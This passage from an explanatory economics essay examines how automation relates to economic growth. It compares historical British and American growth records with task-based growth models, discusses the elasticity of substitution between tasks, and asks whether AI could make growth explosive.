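| Machines' advantage, at least | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | – |

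The first two rows are in percentage points a year. Automation accounts for more than half of TFP growth throughout this range of σ. The last column is much more worrying, because if machines had taken over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on their advantage would be close to zero, and negative in software. The true advantage could still be large, but the calculation would no longer be evidence that automation drove growth.

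Halving the rate corresponds to a fairly ordinary error in the scores. If machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, halving the rate lowers their 2023 share from 81% to 64%. Two careful people could easily differ by that much on a list that includes managing a factory. The January draft was less sensitive to the rate. With σ at 0.5, halving it still left an advantage of 1.2 points and a loss of 45%. Lowering σ has made the results depend more on the language model's scores.

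### Other counts of the same history

In Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that he and Keller Scholl studied all US jobs from 1999 to 2019 and found no net change in the overall level of automation. Jones and Tonetti's automated share, by contrast, rose from 72% in 2000 to 81% in 2023. Both findings could be right, because the baseline for a job's level of automation moves as the content of the job changes. Hanson also suspects that habits of language hide some of the change. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019.

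It is also possible to infer the automated share from industry statistics without judging any tasks. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, build a model with two kinds of progress: machines get better at the tasks they do, or they take over tasks from people. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who works with Tonetti.) If people themselves never improve and there are no other sources of growth, the growth in labour productivity has to come from workers concentrating on fewer tasks. The automation rate is then

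x = (1 − σ) × growth of labour productivity.

With Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, the formula gives 0.7 × 2.3, or 1.6% a year, very close to ChatGPT's 1.7%. The two agree less well in single sectors. The formula gives 3.1% for agriculture, compared with ChatGPT's 2.0%, and 10.5% for computers, compared with 4.2%. At 10.5% a year, people in the computer industry would have lost 96% of their tasks in thirty years. The method treats all productivity growth as automation, so the inferred rate is too high wherever productivity also grew for other reasons.

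The two approaches also give different estimates of how fast machines have improved. According to Jones and Tonetti, Jones and Liu's series for manufacturing shows that machines have hardly become more productive at their tasks since 1960. In Jones and Tonetti's own results, machine productivity grows at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity in every sector.

A third kind of estimate measures the quantity of work instead of counting tasks. One rough version converts the work of machines into "worker-equivalents", each equal to what an average worker in 1700 could do in a year. By this measure, the world has about 4 billion human workers and about 100 billion worker-equivalents of machine work, so people do about 4% of the total.

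The difference between America and the world doesn't seem large enough to reconcile that figure with the 19% of tasks that people still do in American business. The two figures would be consistent if the average automated task involved between five and six times as many worker-equivalents as the average human task. This is quite plausible, since people use far more of things like cloth and transport once machines make them cheap. The human share of work can also fall without any task moving from people to machines. If every loom in the world doubled its output, people would do a smaller share of all work even though weavers still had the same tasks.

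The 4% figure is therefore of little use for testing whether automation speeds up growth. In the same rough count, total work grew 16-fold between 1900 and 2020 while human labour grew 2.5-fold, which implies that people did about a quarter of all work in 1900. The human share falls exactly as fast as total work per worker rises. If work means output, steady growth in output per worker counts as steady automation by definition. Inferring the automation rate from labour productivity has much the same flaw, because it uses the growth figures that automation is supposed to explain.

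ChatGPT's scores are rougher, but they don't come from growth figures. Jones and Tonetti told the model to use only sources about the industry itself and no papers on growth theory. The scores can therefore show fast automation without fast growth, as they do for software. By these scores, machines took over tasks in software twice as fast as in retail trade between 1987 and 2017, yet TFP grew by 1.8% a year in software and 1.7% in retail.

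## Output and wage records: how growth changed as work was mechanized

The mismatch seen in software between automation and growth also appears in the whole American economy, over a much longer period. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, calculates that output per person grew by an average of 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007, through the arrival of the tractor, the combine harvester and the computer. Growth before 1800 was close to zero, so records that start before then look very different.

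### Growth per person since 1086

The British figures below come from *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022), which starts with the Domesday survey of 1086. The American figures from 1870 onward come from Jones.

| Britain | Growth per person, per year | United States | Growth per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 | 0.13% | – | – |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19% | – | – |
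| 1750s–1800s | 0.44% | – | – |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74% | 1800–1870 | about 1.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 1870–1929 | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1929–1950 | 2.4% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4% | 1950–1973 | 2.5% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.7% | 1973–1995 | 1.8% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.4% | 1995–2007 | 2.1% |
| 2007–2018 | 0.3% | – | – |

The British series covers England up to 1700, Great Britain up to 1870 and the United Kingdom after that. The rates for 1913–1950 and 1929–1950 follow from the published rates for other periods. The American rate for 1800–1870 is the least reliable number in the table. In economist Angus Maddison's historical data, US growth averages about 1.76% a year since 1800 and 1.95% since 1870, which implies roughly 1.4% for the first seventy years.

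On these figures, British income per person has risen about elevenfold since 1800. American income per person rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, and around fortyfold since 1800, or about thirtyfold if the early growth rate is lowered by half a percentage point. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones gives a more than twentyfold rise since 1820, after a doubling over the previous eighteen centuries.

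The well-known steady growth rate of 2% a year applies mostly to the United States. Britain's growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1870 to 2018, ranging from 0.2% between 1913 and 1929 to 2.4% after the Second World War. Economists treat the United States as the "frontier", the country with the best technology and highest income, and distinguish it from countries further behind, which can grow faster for a while by copying existing technology.

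### The start date decides the answer

Growth rates in the leading countries rose during industrialization and then stopped rising, so whether automation appears to have sped up growth depends on the year the comparison starts.

| Dividing year | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 1820, the West | 0.15% (1500–1820) | 1.64% (1820–2006) |
| 1900, the West | 1.24% (1820–1900) | 1.94% (1900–2006) |
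| 1929, United States | 1.76% (1870–1929) | 2.23% (1929–2007) |
| 1950, United States | 2.06% (1900–1950) | 2.16% (1950–2007) |
| 1973, United States | 2.50% (1950–1973) | 1.93% (1973–2007) |

A baseline of 1820 shows a tenfold acceleration in growth, while a baseline of 1950 shows almost none, although the labour needed to grow wheat was then falling faster than ever. The pattern is similar for the world as a whole. The textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts growth in world output per person at perhaps 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1800, roughly 1% in the nineteenth century and about 2% in the twentieth.

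Automation may still have mattered after 1870, even though the growth rate stayed constant, because growth might have fallen without it. Jones and Tonetti's frozen economy is meant to capture this possibility. A constant 2% rate also adds more money as incomes rise. In 1870 it added about $60 a year to an average American income of $3,000, while by 2014 it added $1,000 to an income of $50,000.

The best sign that growth did respond the first time comes from Broadberry's figures for separate parts of the British economy. They give the annual growth of output per worker:

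| | 1700–1759 | 1759–1801 | 1801–1851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 0.32% | 0.57% | 1.23% |
| Services | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.71% |
| Agriculture | 0.57% | 0.41% | 0.10% |

Growth sped up most in industry, which had most of the new machines, and nearly stopped in farming, which had few. Services fit this pattern less well, since their growth also nearly tripled with much less machinery.

Britain had spinning machines by the 1760s, but its income per person grew by less than 1% a year until well into the twentieth century. Income per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the second half of the seventeenth, when it rose by 0.82% a year. But the population was shrinking slightly in the earlier period and growing by 1.34% a year in the later one. The change is therefore clearer in total output, whose growth rose from 0.49% a year in the early eighteenth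 century to 2.08% in the early nineteenth.

Broadberry attributes much of Britain's rise to its having fewer and milder declines. Italy and Spain also had periods of growth, but they lost the gains afterwards. Mechanization may have little to do with why Britain kept its gains.

### Measuring productivity with wages and the plague

Output figures for the centuries before 1800 rely heavily on reconstruction. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson avoid these figures by inferring English productivity between 1250 and 1870 mainly from wages and population. They use the wages of unskilled building workers, averaged by decade and adjusted for prices.

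In the simplest version of their model, the real wage is

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α,

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is labour, and α measures how important land is in production. More people on the same land means that each extra worker adds less, so the wage falls. Higher productivity raises the wage at any given population.

Until about 1630, English wages moved in the opposite direction to population. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This implies that productivity had grown little if at all, since growth would have raised wages at the same population. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together.

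Bouscasse and colleagues estimate how strongly population affects wages by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down. The resulting slope is 0.70, so doubling the population would cut the wage by 38% if nothing else changed.

Their main estimate is that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by about 5% per decade, or roughly 0.5% a year, from 1810 to 1860. Broadberry, who works from output and inputs instead, also finds slow productivity growth, at 0.31% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s.

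These dates are uncertain. In the simple version of the model, Bouscasse and colleagues find a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680, though the fuller versions favour 1600 more strongly. They also fix the second change at 1810 in advance, so they can't use the model to confirm that growth sped up then rather than in 1790 or 1830. Using a different method, Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. Part of the gap comes from an error in Clark's better-known 2010 series, which produced a false drop of about 22% in the 1540s.

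If productivity growth began around 1600, more than a century before powered machinery, then mechanization can't have started it, though it may have made growth faster.

### Wages, population and land rents after 1750

England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages fell slightly even though productivity was rising. Historians call this stagnation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who blamed capitalists for keeping the gains. People still cite it in debates about automation as a warning that workers may wait decades to share in the gains.

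Bouscasse and colleagues think population growth better explains the pause in wage growth. In their view, more workers on the same land pushed wages down about as fast as productivity pushed them up. If so, the pause is little evidence about the effect of machines, because England would have had a similar one with any technology that let the population grow. However, daily wages don't fully measure living standards. Broadberry points out that people worked more days a year, so income per person could rise while the daily wage did not.

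Land rents reveal a different change. In the model, the rent of an acre is

rent = α × output / land.

Labour and capital grew enormously after 1760, but rents rose only modestly. For that to happen, α must have fallen, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it dropped from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. How fast productivity seems to have grown depends heavily on whether the model allows for this:

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600–1800 | Productivity growth per decade, after 1810 |
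|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important | 2% | 5% |

The third version attributes about two-thirds of what the second counts as productivity growth after 1810 to the economy's declining dependence on land. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice of label depends on how detailed a model one wants.

They attribute the escape to steam. Before steam, most energy for work came from people and animals, and much of the heat came from firewood. Producing food, fodder and firewood took land, while coal took hardly any. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of the energy used in England and Wales, and total energy use was nearly eleven times what it had been in 1700.

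### Could replacing labour do what replacing land did?

Some people who expect explosive growth from AI see a precedent here. They argue that from 1600 to 1800 a new and inventive part of the economy grew in the towns, but a shortage of land held it back. Around 1800 steam power removed the shortage by replacing land with coal, and growth accelerated. They see human labour as the scarce input today, and argue that growth could accelerate again if AI and robots can replace it.

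This argument is better than simple extrapolation because it explains why two centuries of invention before 1800 achieved so little and later invention achieved so much. It also suggests why economists might fail to foresee a takeoff. According to VoxEU, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth. They took the limited supply of land for granted while coal was making that limit less important.

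The model supports the importance of such a bottleneck. The wage towards which the economy tends in the long run, in logarithms, is

w̄ = μ / (α · γ) + constant,

where μ is productivity growth and γ is how strongly higher incomes raise population growth. With productivity growing by 6% per decade, the long-run wage is four times what it would be without growth if α is 0.49, and 19 times if α is 0.22. (These values of α come from a version that allows for changes in days worked.) The same rate of invention is worth far more once land has stopped getting in the way.

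But supporters of the argument claim more than the paper does. They hold that the escape from land would have been enough to produce the takeoff on its own, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues credit it with much of the acceleration in output and find that productivity growth also more than doubled. Their model includes rents but not coal, and rents can stay low for reasons other than coal. As people grew richer, they spent a smaller part of their income on food. Imported grain and cotton would also have held English rents down, by using land elsewhere.

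The economy may have begun to depend less on land well before 1760. Coal already supplied half of the energy in 1700 and 61% in 1750, largely before steam engines could have used much of it. Broadberry describes Robert Allen's explanation that London's growth drove up the price of firewood until households switched to coal. Bouscasse and colleagues hold α constant until 1760 because their data on rents and capital start in that year.

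Estimates of how much land held the economy back also differ. Broadberry gives land a weight of 20% in production until the 1830s and 10% after that, compared with the 54% and 29% in the other model. In his accounts, shrinking farmland per person reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a year between the 1690s and the 1830s. With a weight of 54%, the reduction would have been nearly three times as large. If Broadberry's weights are closer to the truth, removing the land bottleneck achieved much less than the other model implies.

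Between 1760 and 1860, as land became less important, labour's weight in production rose from 0.23 to 0.36. The economy came to depend more on workers, despite the spinning mills and power looms. So even if the land argument is right about the industrial revolution, the takeoff shows what happened when an economy replaced land, and no economy has yet replaced labour on that scale. Supporters of the argument concede that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. They suggest watching whether the whole supply chain behind AI, from chip factories to power stations, comes to need fewer people.

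During Britain's takeoff, the growth rate of total output rose roughly fourfold over about a century. A fourfold rise from today's rate of about 3% would take world growth to about 13% a year, which would be very fast but less than half of the 30% that counts as explosive. Land lost only about half of its importance in that century, and a technology that removed nearly all of the need for labour could raise growth by more, though we can't tell how much more from the English example.

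### Other explanations of the timing

Allen gives automation a more central role in the industrial revolution. In eighteenth-century Britain, wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal became profitable there first. Firms in Jones and Tonetti's model make the same cost comparison when they decide whether to automate a task. In Allen's account, mechanization was partly a result of earlier growth, because the growth of trade and cities in the seventeenth century had raised wages.

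Joel Mokyr emphasises knowledge instead, especially the contact between scientists and skilled craftsmen. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tests this idea using English publications, separating knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do things. Both grew slowly after 1700 and markedly faster by the middle of the century, and practical knowledge sped up more. That fits Mokyr's timing, but it also fits Allen's, since profitable machines would have given people a reason to write technical books. Broadberry, following the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, sees the two explanations as complementary.

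These accounts explain why growth rose, and Davidson also tries to explain why it stopped rising. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth kept speeding up. Around 1880 richer families began to have fewer children, and more output no longer led to more people. Broadberry's data fit this date. British population growth slowed from 1.34% a year in the early nineteenth century to 1.0% between 1870 and 1913, and then to about half of that.

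If Davidson is right, the steady 2% is poor evidence that automation has weak effects, because mechanization continued after 1870 while one of the main forces that had been speeding up growth disappeared. The same history would then be consistent with another acceleration if AI systems could take the place of the missing people. One weakness of this explanation is that it relies on estimates of very early growth that nobody can check closely. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England from 1250 to 1600, although they add that a rate as slow as the one implied by world population figures, about 0.4% per decade, would be within their margin of error.

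### What national totals leave mixed together

None of these series separates the effects of automation from those of trade, new products, schooling or better seed, though economists can estimate and subtract the contributions of some inputs. Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones attributes 0.3 percentage points of that growth to changes in the workforce, including more education, and 0.1 to more capital relative to output. The residual of 2.0 points includes automation and all other unmeasured influences.

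The residual doesn't follow the available estimates of automation very closely. It fell from 3.2 points a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 in 1973–1990, but people lost tasks to machines slightly faster after 1975 than before, according to the language model's scores. Either those scores are wrong or something else caused most of the slowdown. Economists still disagree about the cause, so slow growth isn't reliable evidence that automation has stalled.

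Some of the totals also contain little information about productivity because of how they are constructed. Broadberry's estimates for the years before 1870 assume that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as the population, which rules out any gain in output per person. American statisticians do much the same for government, so its measured productivity growth is close to zero almost by assumption. If machines saved labour in these activities, the totals would largely exclude the gain.

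Measured growth also depends on the choice of price index. Replacing one British index with another raises measured growth between 1950 and 1990 by about 0.3 percentage points a year. New products are even harder to account for, because an index that compares each year with the one before misses most of the benefit of having something like X-rays at all. Measured growth since 1800 is therefore probably too low. It is very unlikely that explosive growth has gone unmeasured, though, because the total output of the leading economies would have to be growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster than measured. The error could conceal an acceleration only if it had grown over time.

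### Transformative, but far from explosive

Karnofsky defines transformative change by comparison with the industrial revolution, so the industrial period qualifies almost by definition. The records support this choice of benchmark, since income in the West rose more than twentyfold in under two centuries and each generation came to expect a better life than the last.

As work was mechanized, economic growth stayed far below 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. In Broadberry's tables, total British output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 2.9% a year. World output has grown by around 3% a year.

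Growth per person in the West rose by less than two percentage points between the centuries before 1820 and the twentieth century, but this multiplied the growth rate by about thirteen. The implications for future growth depend on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio. Another two-point rise would be welcome but nowhere near explosive, while another tenfold rise in world growth would take it from 3% to 30%. In the estimates Davidson uses, the last tenfold rise, to 3%, took far less time than the one before it.

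## Growth models: why automating most tasks can leave growth steady

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023, while growth per person stayed near 2% a year. In the simplest growth model, growth should have more than tripled, but in others it can stay level until machines do almost everything. The models differ mainly in σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

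### Zeira's model, in which automation speeds up growth

The simplest model comes from a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate it in terms of tasks. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles.) People do some tasks, machines do the rest, and output is the product of all of them, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If firms assign workers and machines in the best way, this simplifies to

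Y = A · K^β · L^(1−β),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and β is the automated share of tasks. Output per worker, y, then depends on capital per worker, k:

y = A · k^β.

In growth rates, this becomes

growth of y = g + β × growth of k,

where g is the growth rate of A. If people invest a constant fraction of their income, capital eventually grows as fast as output. Replacing the growth of k with the growth of y and rearranging gives

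growth of y = g / (1 − β).

Dividing by 1 − β accounts for a feedback loop. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. The loop gets stronger as machines can do more of the tasks.

Capital's share of income in this model is β, because each task accounts for a fixed share of spending no matter how cheap it becomes. ParrotRobot's income test for AGI relied on this property.

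The table compares the model with the record for American private business, using Jones and Tonetti's figures for tasks and income.

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that machines do (β) | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income in Zeira's model | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's actual share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Long-run growth in Zeira's model, starting from 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

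Growth should have risen about 3.5 times, but it did not rise. The growth formula could still be right if g happened to fall from 1.3% a year to 0.4% as β rose, or because an economy takes decades to reach its long-run growth rate. Neither explanation accounts for capital's share of income, which in this model rises as soon as tasks are automated. The actual share was slightly lower in 2000 than in 1950, and even after a rise of nine points it is only about half of what the model implies.

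Errors in the rough estimates of β are unlikely to explain why it exceeds capital's share. Even if the automation rate were halved, β would have reached 64% by 2023, still far above capital's share. Aghion and colleagues conclude that Zeira's model needs changing, because growth and capital's share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

### Poor substitutes and weak links

Multiplying tasks together, as Zeira does, amounts to assuming that σ is exactly 1. A more general formula allows other values:

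Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its importance. When σ is below 1, the power inside the brackets is negative, so a task that becomes abundant adds almost nothing to the sum, while a scarce one dominates it.

If an economy starts with one unit each of two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in the first raises output by 82%, and an unlimited increase only doubles it. In Zeira's model, the tenfold increase would more than triple output, and output would have no upper limit.

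The second task in this example is a weak link. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog summarising a recent article by Charles Jones, repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its rubber seals became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle was lost although its other parts worked. Jones also notes that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s without being 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

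Weak links also affect prices. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-growing ones expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. With σ at 0.3, halving the price of one task relative to the others raises the relative quantity that people buy by

2^0.3 ≈ 1.23,

or 23%. Relative spending on the task therefore falls by 38%. The cheaper machines make a task, the smaller its weight in the economy becomes, and the less any further improvement in it adds to growth.

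### Automation and better machines pull in opposite directions

Aghion and colleagues add automation to this setting. Machines do a share β of the tasks, and firms spread capital evenly over those tasks and labour evenly over the others. The two shares of income are then in the ratio

capital's share / labour's share = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K / L)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

Capital's share of income rises as machines take over more tasks, as in Zeira's model. It falls as capital per worker grows, because plentiful machines lower the price of what they produce. If both happen at once, the share can stay level.

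Automation also acts more like an increase in labour than an increase in capital, an effect that Aghion and colleagues call surprising. Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, one each. When machines take over 50 of the tasks, two workers can do each of the other 50. Doubling the labour on those tasks is valuable because they were the bottleneck. Meanwhile, the capital is spread over more tasks, so there is less for each.

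The consequence for growth is easiest to see if automation is the only kind of technical progress. Let machines take over a constant fraction x of people's remaining tasks each year. Turned round, the formula that Jones and Liu used to infer the automation rate then gives the long-run growth of output per worker:

growth of y = x / (1 − σ).

With the estimated values of 1.7% for x and 0.3 for σ, growth is 2.4% a year. It stays at that rate whether machines do 33%, 81% or 99% of tasks, as long as they keep taking over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Automation causes all of the growth in this model, and growth would die out if automation stopped, so steady growth doesn't show that automation has weak effects.

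Aghion and colleagues simulate a case of this kind in which growth settles at 2% a year. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly everything. People still earn about two-thirds of all income for doing a shrinking share of tasks, because each of those tasks is essential and expensive. This result requires automation to be slow enough relative to investment; if it is too fast, capital's share goes to 100% and labor no longer limits growth.

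This case unrealistically assumes that machines never get better at the tasks they already do, as ploughs and tractors did. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this, and find that when machines do improve, growth, capital's share or both tend to rise. In one simulation, general technology improves by 2% a year and automation moves at exactly the speed that holds capital's share constant for 150 years, but growth accelerates throughout. In another, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years of none. The result resembles the recent American combination of a high capital share and slow growth, although other choices of numbers give different patterns. The simulations show that steady growth is possible under heavy automation, but they give little reason to expect it.

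Jones and Liu make better machines part of the explanation. Automation raises capital's share of income, better machines lower it by making their output cheaper, and the two can cancel out long before automation is complete. In the notation of Aghion and colleagues, capital's share stays constant only if

x = β × (1 − σ) × growth of effective capital per worker,

where a machine that becomes twice as good counts as two machines. If β is 60%, roughly its average since 1950, and x is 1.7%, effective capital per worker has to grow by 4% a year. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates imply that the quantity of capital per unit of labour grew by about 3.1% a year, which leaves about one percentage point for better machines. (Their own estimate of the machines' advantage is much higher, at 3.6 points. In their model, newly automated tasks are the ones machines do worst, so these tasks use up more capital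 than the rest.)

These numbers are believable, but a balance that depends on the right numbers could easily fail. Jones and Liu also build a version in which the speed of automation results from firms' own innovation instead of being assumed. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) develop this approach with machines that improve as data accumulates, and they reach the opposite prediction about capital's share of income. In their model, machines improve as quickly at the tasks they are about to take over as at those they already do. Automation therefore outweighs Baumol's effect, and capital's share keeps rising even when tasks are poor substitutes. In the United States, capital's share was flat from 1950 to 2000, as a balance would require, and then rose by nine points, as Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model would predict.

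For workers, how much machines improve matters as much as how many tasks are automated. On this basis, Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation benefit them. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker replaces the worker without lowering prices much.

### What free farm work would have been worth in 1800

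The weak-link formula also gives an answer to the question about farming, namely how much richer a country becomes if machines do most of its work for nothing. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs, and machines make unlimited amounts of it free. Let Yᵣ be the output of the remaining tasks and αᵣ their importance. Before the change, their share of costs is

1 − s = αᵣ · (Yᵣ / Y)^((σ−1)/σ).

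After the change, the free tasks drop out of the sum because σ is below 1, so total output is

Y′ = αᵣ^(σ/(σ−1)) · Yᵣ.

If the workers whose tasks became free do nothing else, Yᵣ stays the same, and combining the two equations gives

Y′ / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

If labour is the only input and those workers move to the remaining tasks, the labour on each of these tasks rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Multiplying by that factor gives

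Y′ / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

A simplified model of America in 1800 sets farming at 75% of all costs and ignores land and tools. With σ at 0.3, automating all farm work at no cost multiplies output by 1.8 if the farmers stay idle and by 7.2 if they all find other work. Most of the gain comes from farmers taking other work, which puts four times as many people on the remaining tasks.

| σ | Gain if farm workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other tasks |
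|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.75 | 64 times | 256 times |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

A 7.2-fold gain is enormous, but it happens only once. Spread over 200 years, it adds 1% a year, compared with the roughly 1.7% a year that a thirtyfold rise in American income would require. The prediction that machines would take over three-quarters of the work of 1800 was therefore compatible with ordinary growth. Over three years, the same gain would have nearly doubled output every year, and then growth would have fallen back. The effect on the growth rate depends on how fast machines take over the tasks and how fast people can move to other work.

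The baseline year matters here too. In the earlier worked example, farming takes up only 2% of hours by 2020. Making that work free would raise output by 0.9% if the last farm workers stayed idle and by 2.9% if they moved to other work. Jones and Tonetti find a similarly small effect for software, which makes up about 2% of American output. With a σ of 0.3, even an unlimited supply of free software would add less than 1% to output if nothing else changed.

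### New human tasks as an alternative explanation

In another group of models, growth stays steady because new tasks are added. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), *The Race between Man and Machine*, researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones that people do better than machines. If they invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share stays the same. With β constant, Zeira's formula gives constant growth and a constant capital share of income, even if σ is 1.

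The two kinds of research tend to return to balance because automation lowers the cost of producing with labour. Cheaper labour makes further automation less profitable and new uses for people more profitable, so inventors shift towards those uses. In a shorter article for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that nothing guarantees this effect is strong enough to restore the balance. In the full model, it fails if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, and machines end up doing every task.

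The two explanations can both be right about the same economy because they use different baselines for the automated share. The share climbs towards 100% in Aghion and colleagues' model, which uses a fixed baseline, and stays constant in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, which uses a moving one.

The two explanations differ about where people should be working. If weak links explain the record, workers should be concentrated in old tasks that were never automated, and the huge growth in the number of American teachers fits that well. If new tasks explain it, people should be doing work that didn't exist before. The many new operations in the factories of the 1890s fit this explanation, though they took up only a modest part of the working time.

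Recent evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would predict Hanson and Scholl's finding of no net change in the automation of American jobs, and Jones and Tonetti's rising β can't be evidence against that model because β leaves out new tasks. A better test would be the share of wages that people earn from tasks missing from the old list, though the result would depend on how finely one divides work into tasks.

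The explanations also differ on what would happen if people stopped inventing new human tasks while automation continued at its usual pace. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, labour's share of income would start to fall. In the weak-link model of Aghion and colleagues, nothing need change, because growth never depended on new tasks and the remaining human work stays well paid because it is scarce.

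### Evidence that tasks are poor substitutes

The weak-link explanation requires σ to be below 1, but economists can't observe σ directly. The closest evidence comes from studies of how firms adjust their use of capital and labour when wages change. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower figure is the average that Gechert and colleagues argue for in their review.

These estimates are upper limits for σ because a firm facing higher wages can shift towards products and methods that need less of the expensive tasks, or give some of those tasks to machines. The studies measure both responses together, while σ covers only the first. Since even the combined response is almost always below 1, σ should be lower still. This is decent evidence for the sign of the effect but much weaker for a particular number, and the table for 1800 shows how much the results depend on whether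 σ is 0.3 or 0.5.

Computers offer a more direct test, because their price has fallen so far. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms would have bought so much of it that its share of income rose. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. Any new tasks given to computers over that period should have raised their share, so the decline is a good sign that the effect of falling prices was stronger and that σ is below 1.

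In the late 1990s, however, computers were also getting cheaper very quickly, yet their share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. The model can explain both periods if firms found new uses for computers faster before 2000 than after. But a model with two opposing forces can explain a rise or a fall in almost any series, so this one can't determine σ.

More surprising evidence comes from splitting productivity growth between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti find that, in American private business since 1950, the measured efficiency of labour rose by 2.3% a year while that of capital fell by 1.0% a year. Del Río and Rebelo, in *OECD labour share trends*, find the same pattern in the great majority of 29 rich countries. Automation would produce this pattern if tasks are poor substitutes, because it concentrates labour on fewer tasks and spreads capital over more. That is a more plausible explanation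 than machines getting worse. If σ were above 1, automation would have the opposite effects. The American exceptions include farming, where capital's measured efficiency rose by 2.6% a year, and computer manufacturing, where it rose by 9.5%. Jones and Tonetti suspect that fast improvement in machines, or in productivity generally, outweighed the effect of automation there.

The decline of farm employment looks like further support, but is less useful than it seems. If people start with a share s of their labour in farming and farm productivity rises by a factor a while nothing else improves, the weak-link formula leaves farming with a share of

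s · a^(σ−1) / (s · a^(σ−1) + 1 − s).

With s at 75% and a fiftyfold rise in productivity, 16% of workers would still farm if σ were 0.3. Even if σ were zero, so that people wanted food and everything else in fixed proportions, 6% would. The actual American share is 1.5%. Most of the difference must arise because people's food consumption grows more slowly than their income, an effect separate from σ. Aghion and colleagues mention this effect as one of several that may combine with automation to shrink a sector.

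### Whether the past value of σ holds for AI

All of these estimates come from technologies that could each do a narrow range of things. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) doubts that numbers fitted to the past forty-odd years will still hold once AI arrives. Coey points out that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognized the basic parts of Jones and Tonetti's model, while people who expect rapid growth do so because of what they have learned in the last three to five years.

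Part of this criticism concerns automation and does not dispute the value of σ. σ measures how easily one task can replace another, not how well a machine can replace a person within a task. A robot that could do everything a nurse does would replace the nurse completely, but a hospital would depend on nursing as much as before. Similarly, treating AI systems as "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment, as Coey suggests, would relieve the labour shortage that holds back growth in the model without making any task less essential.

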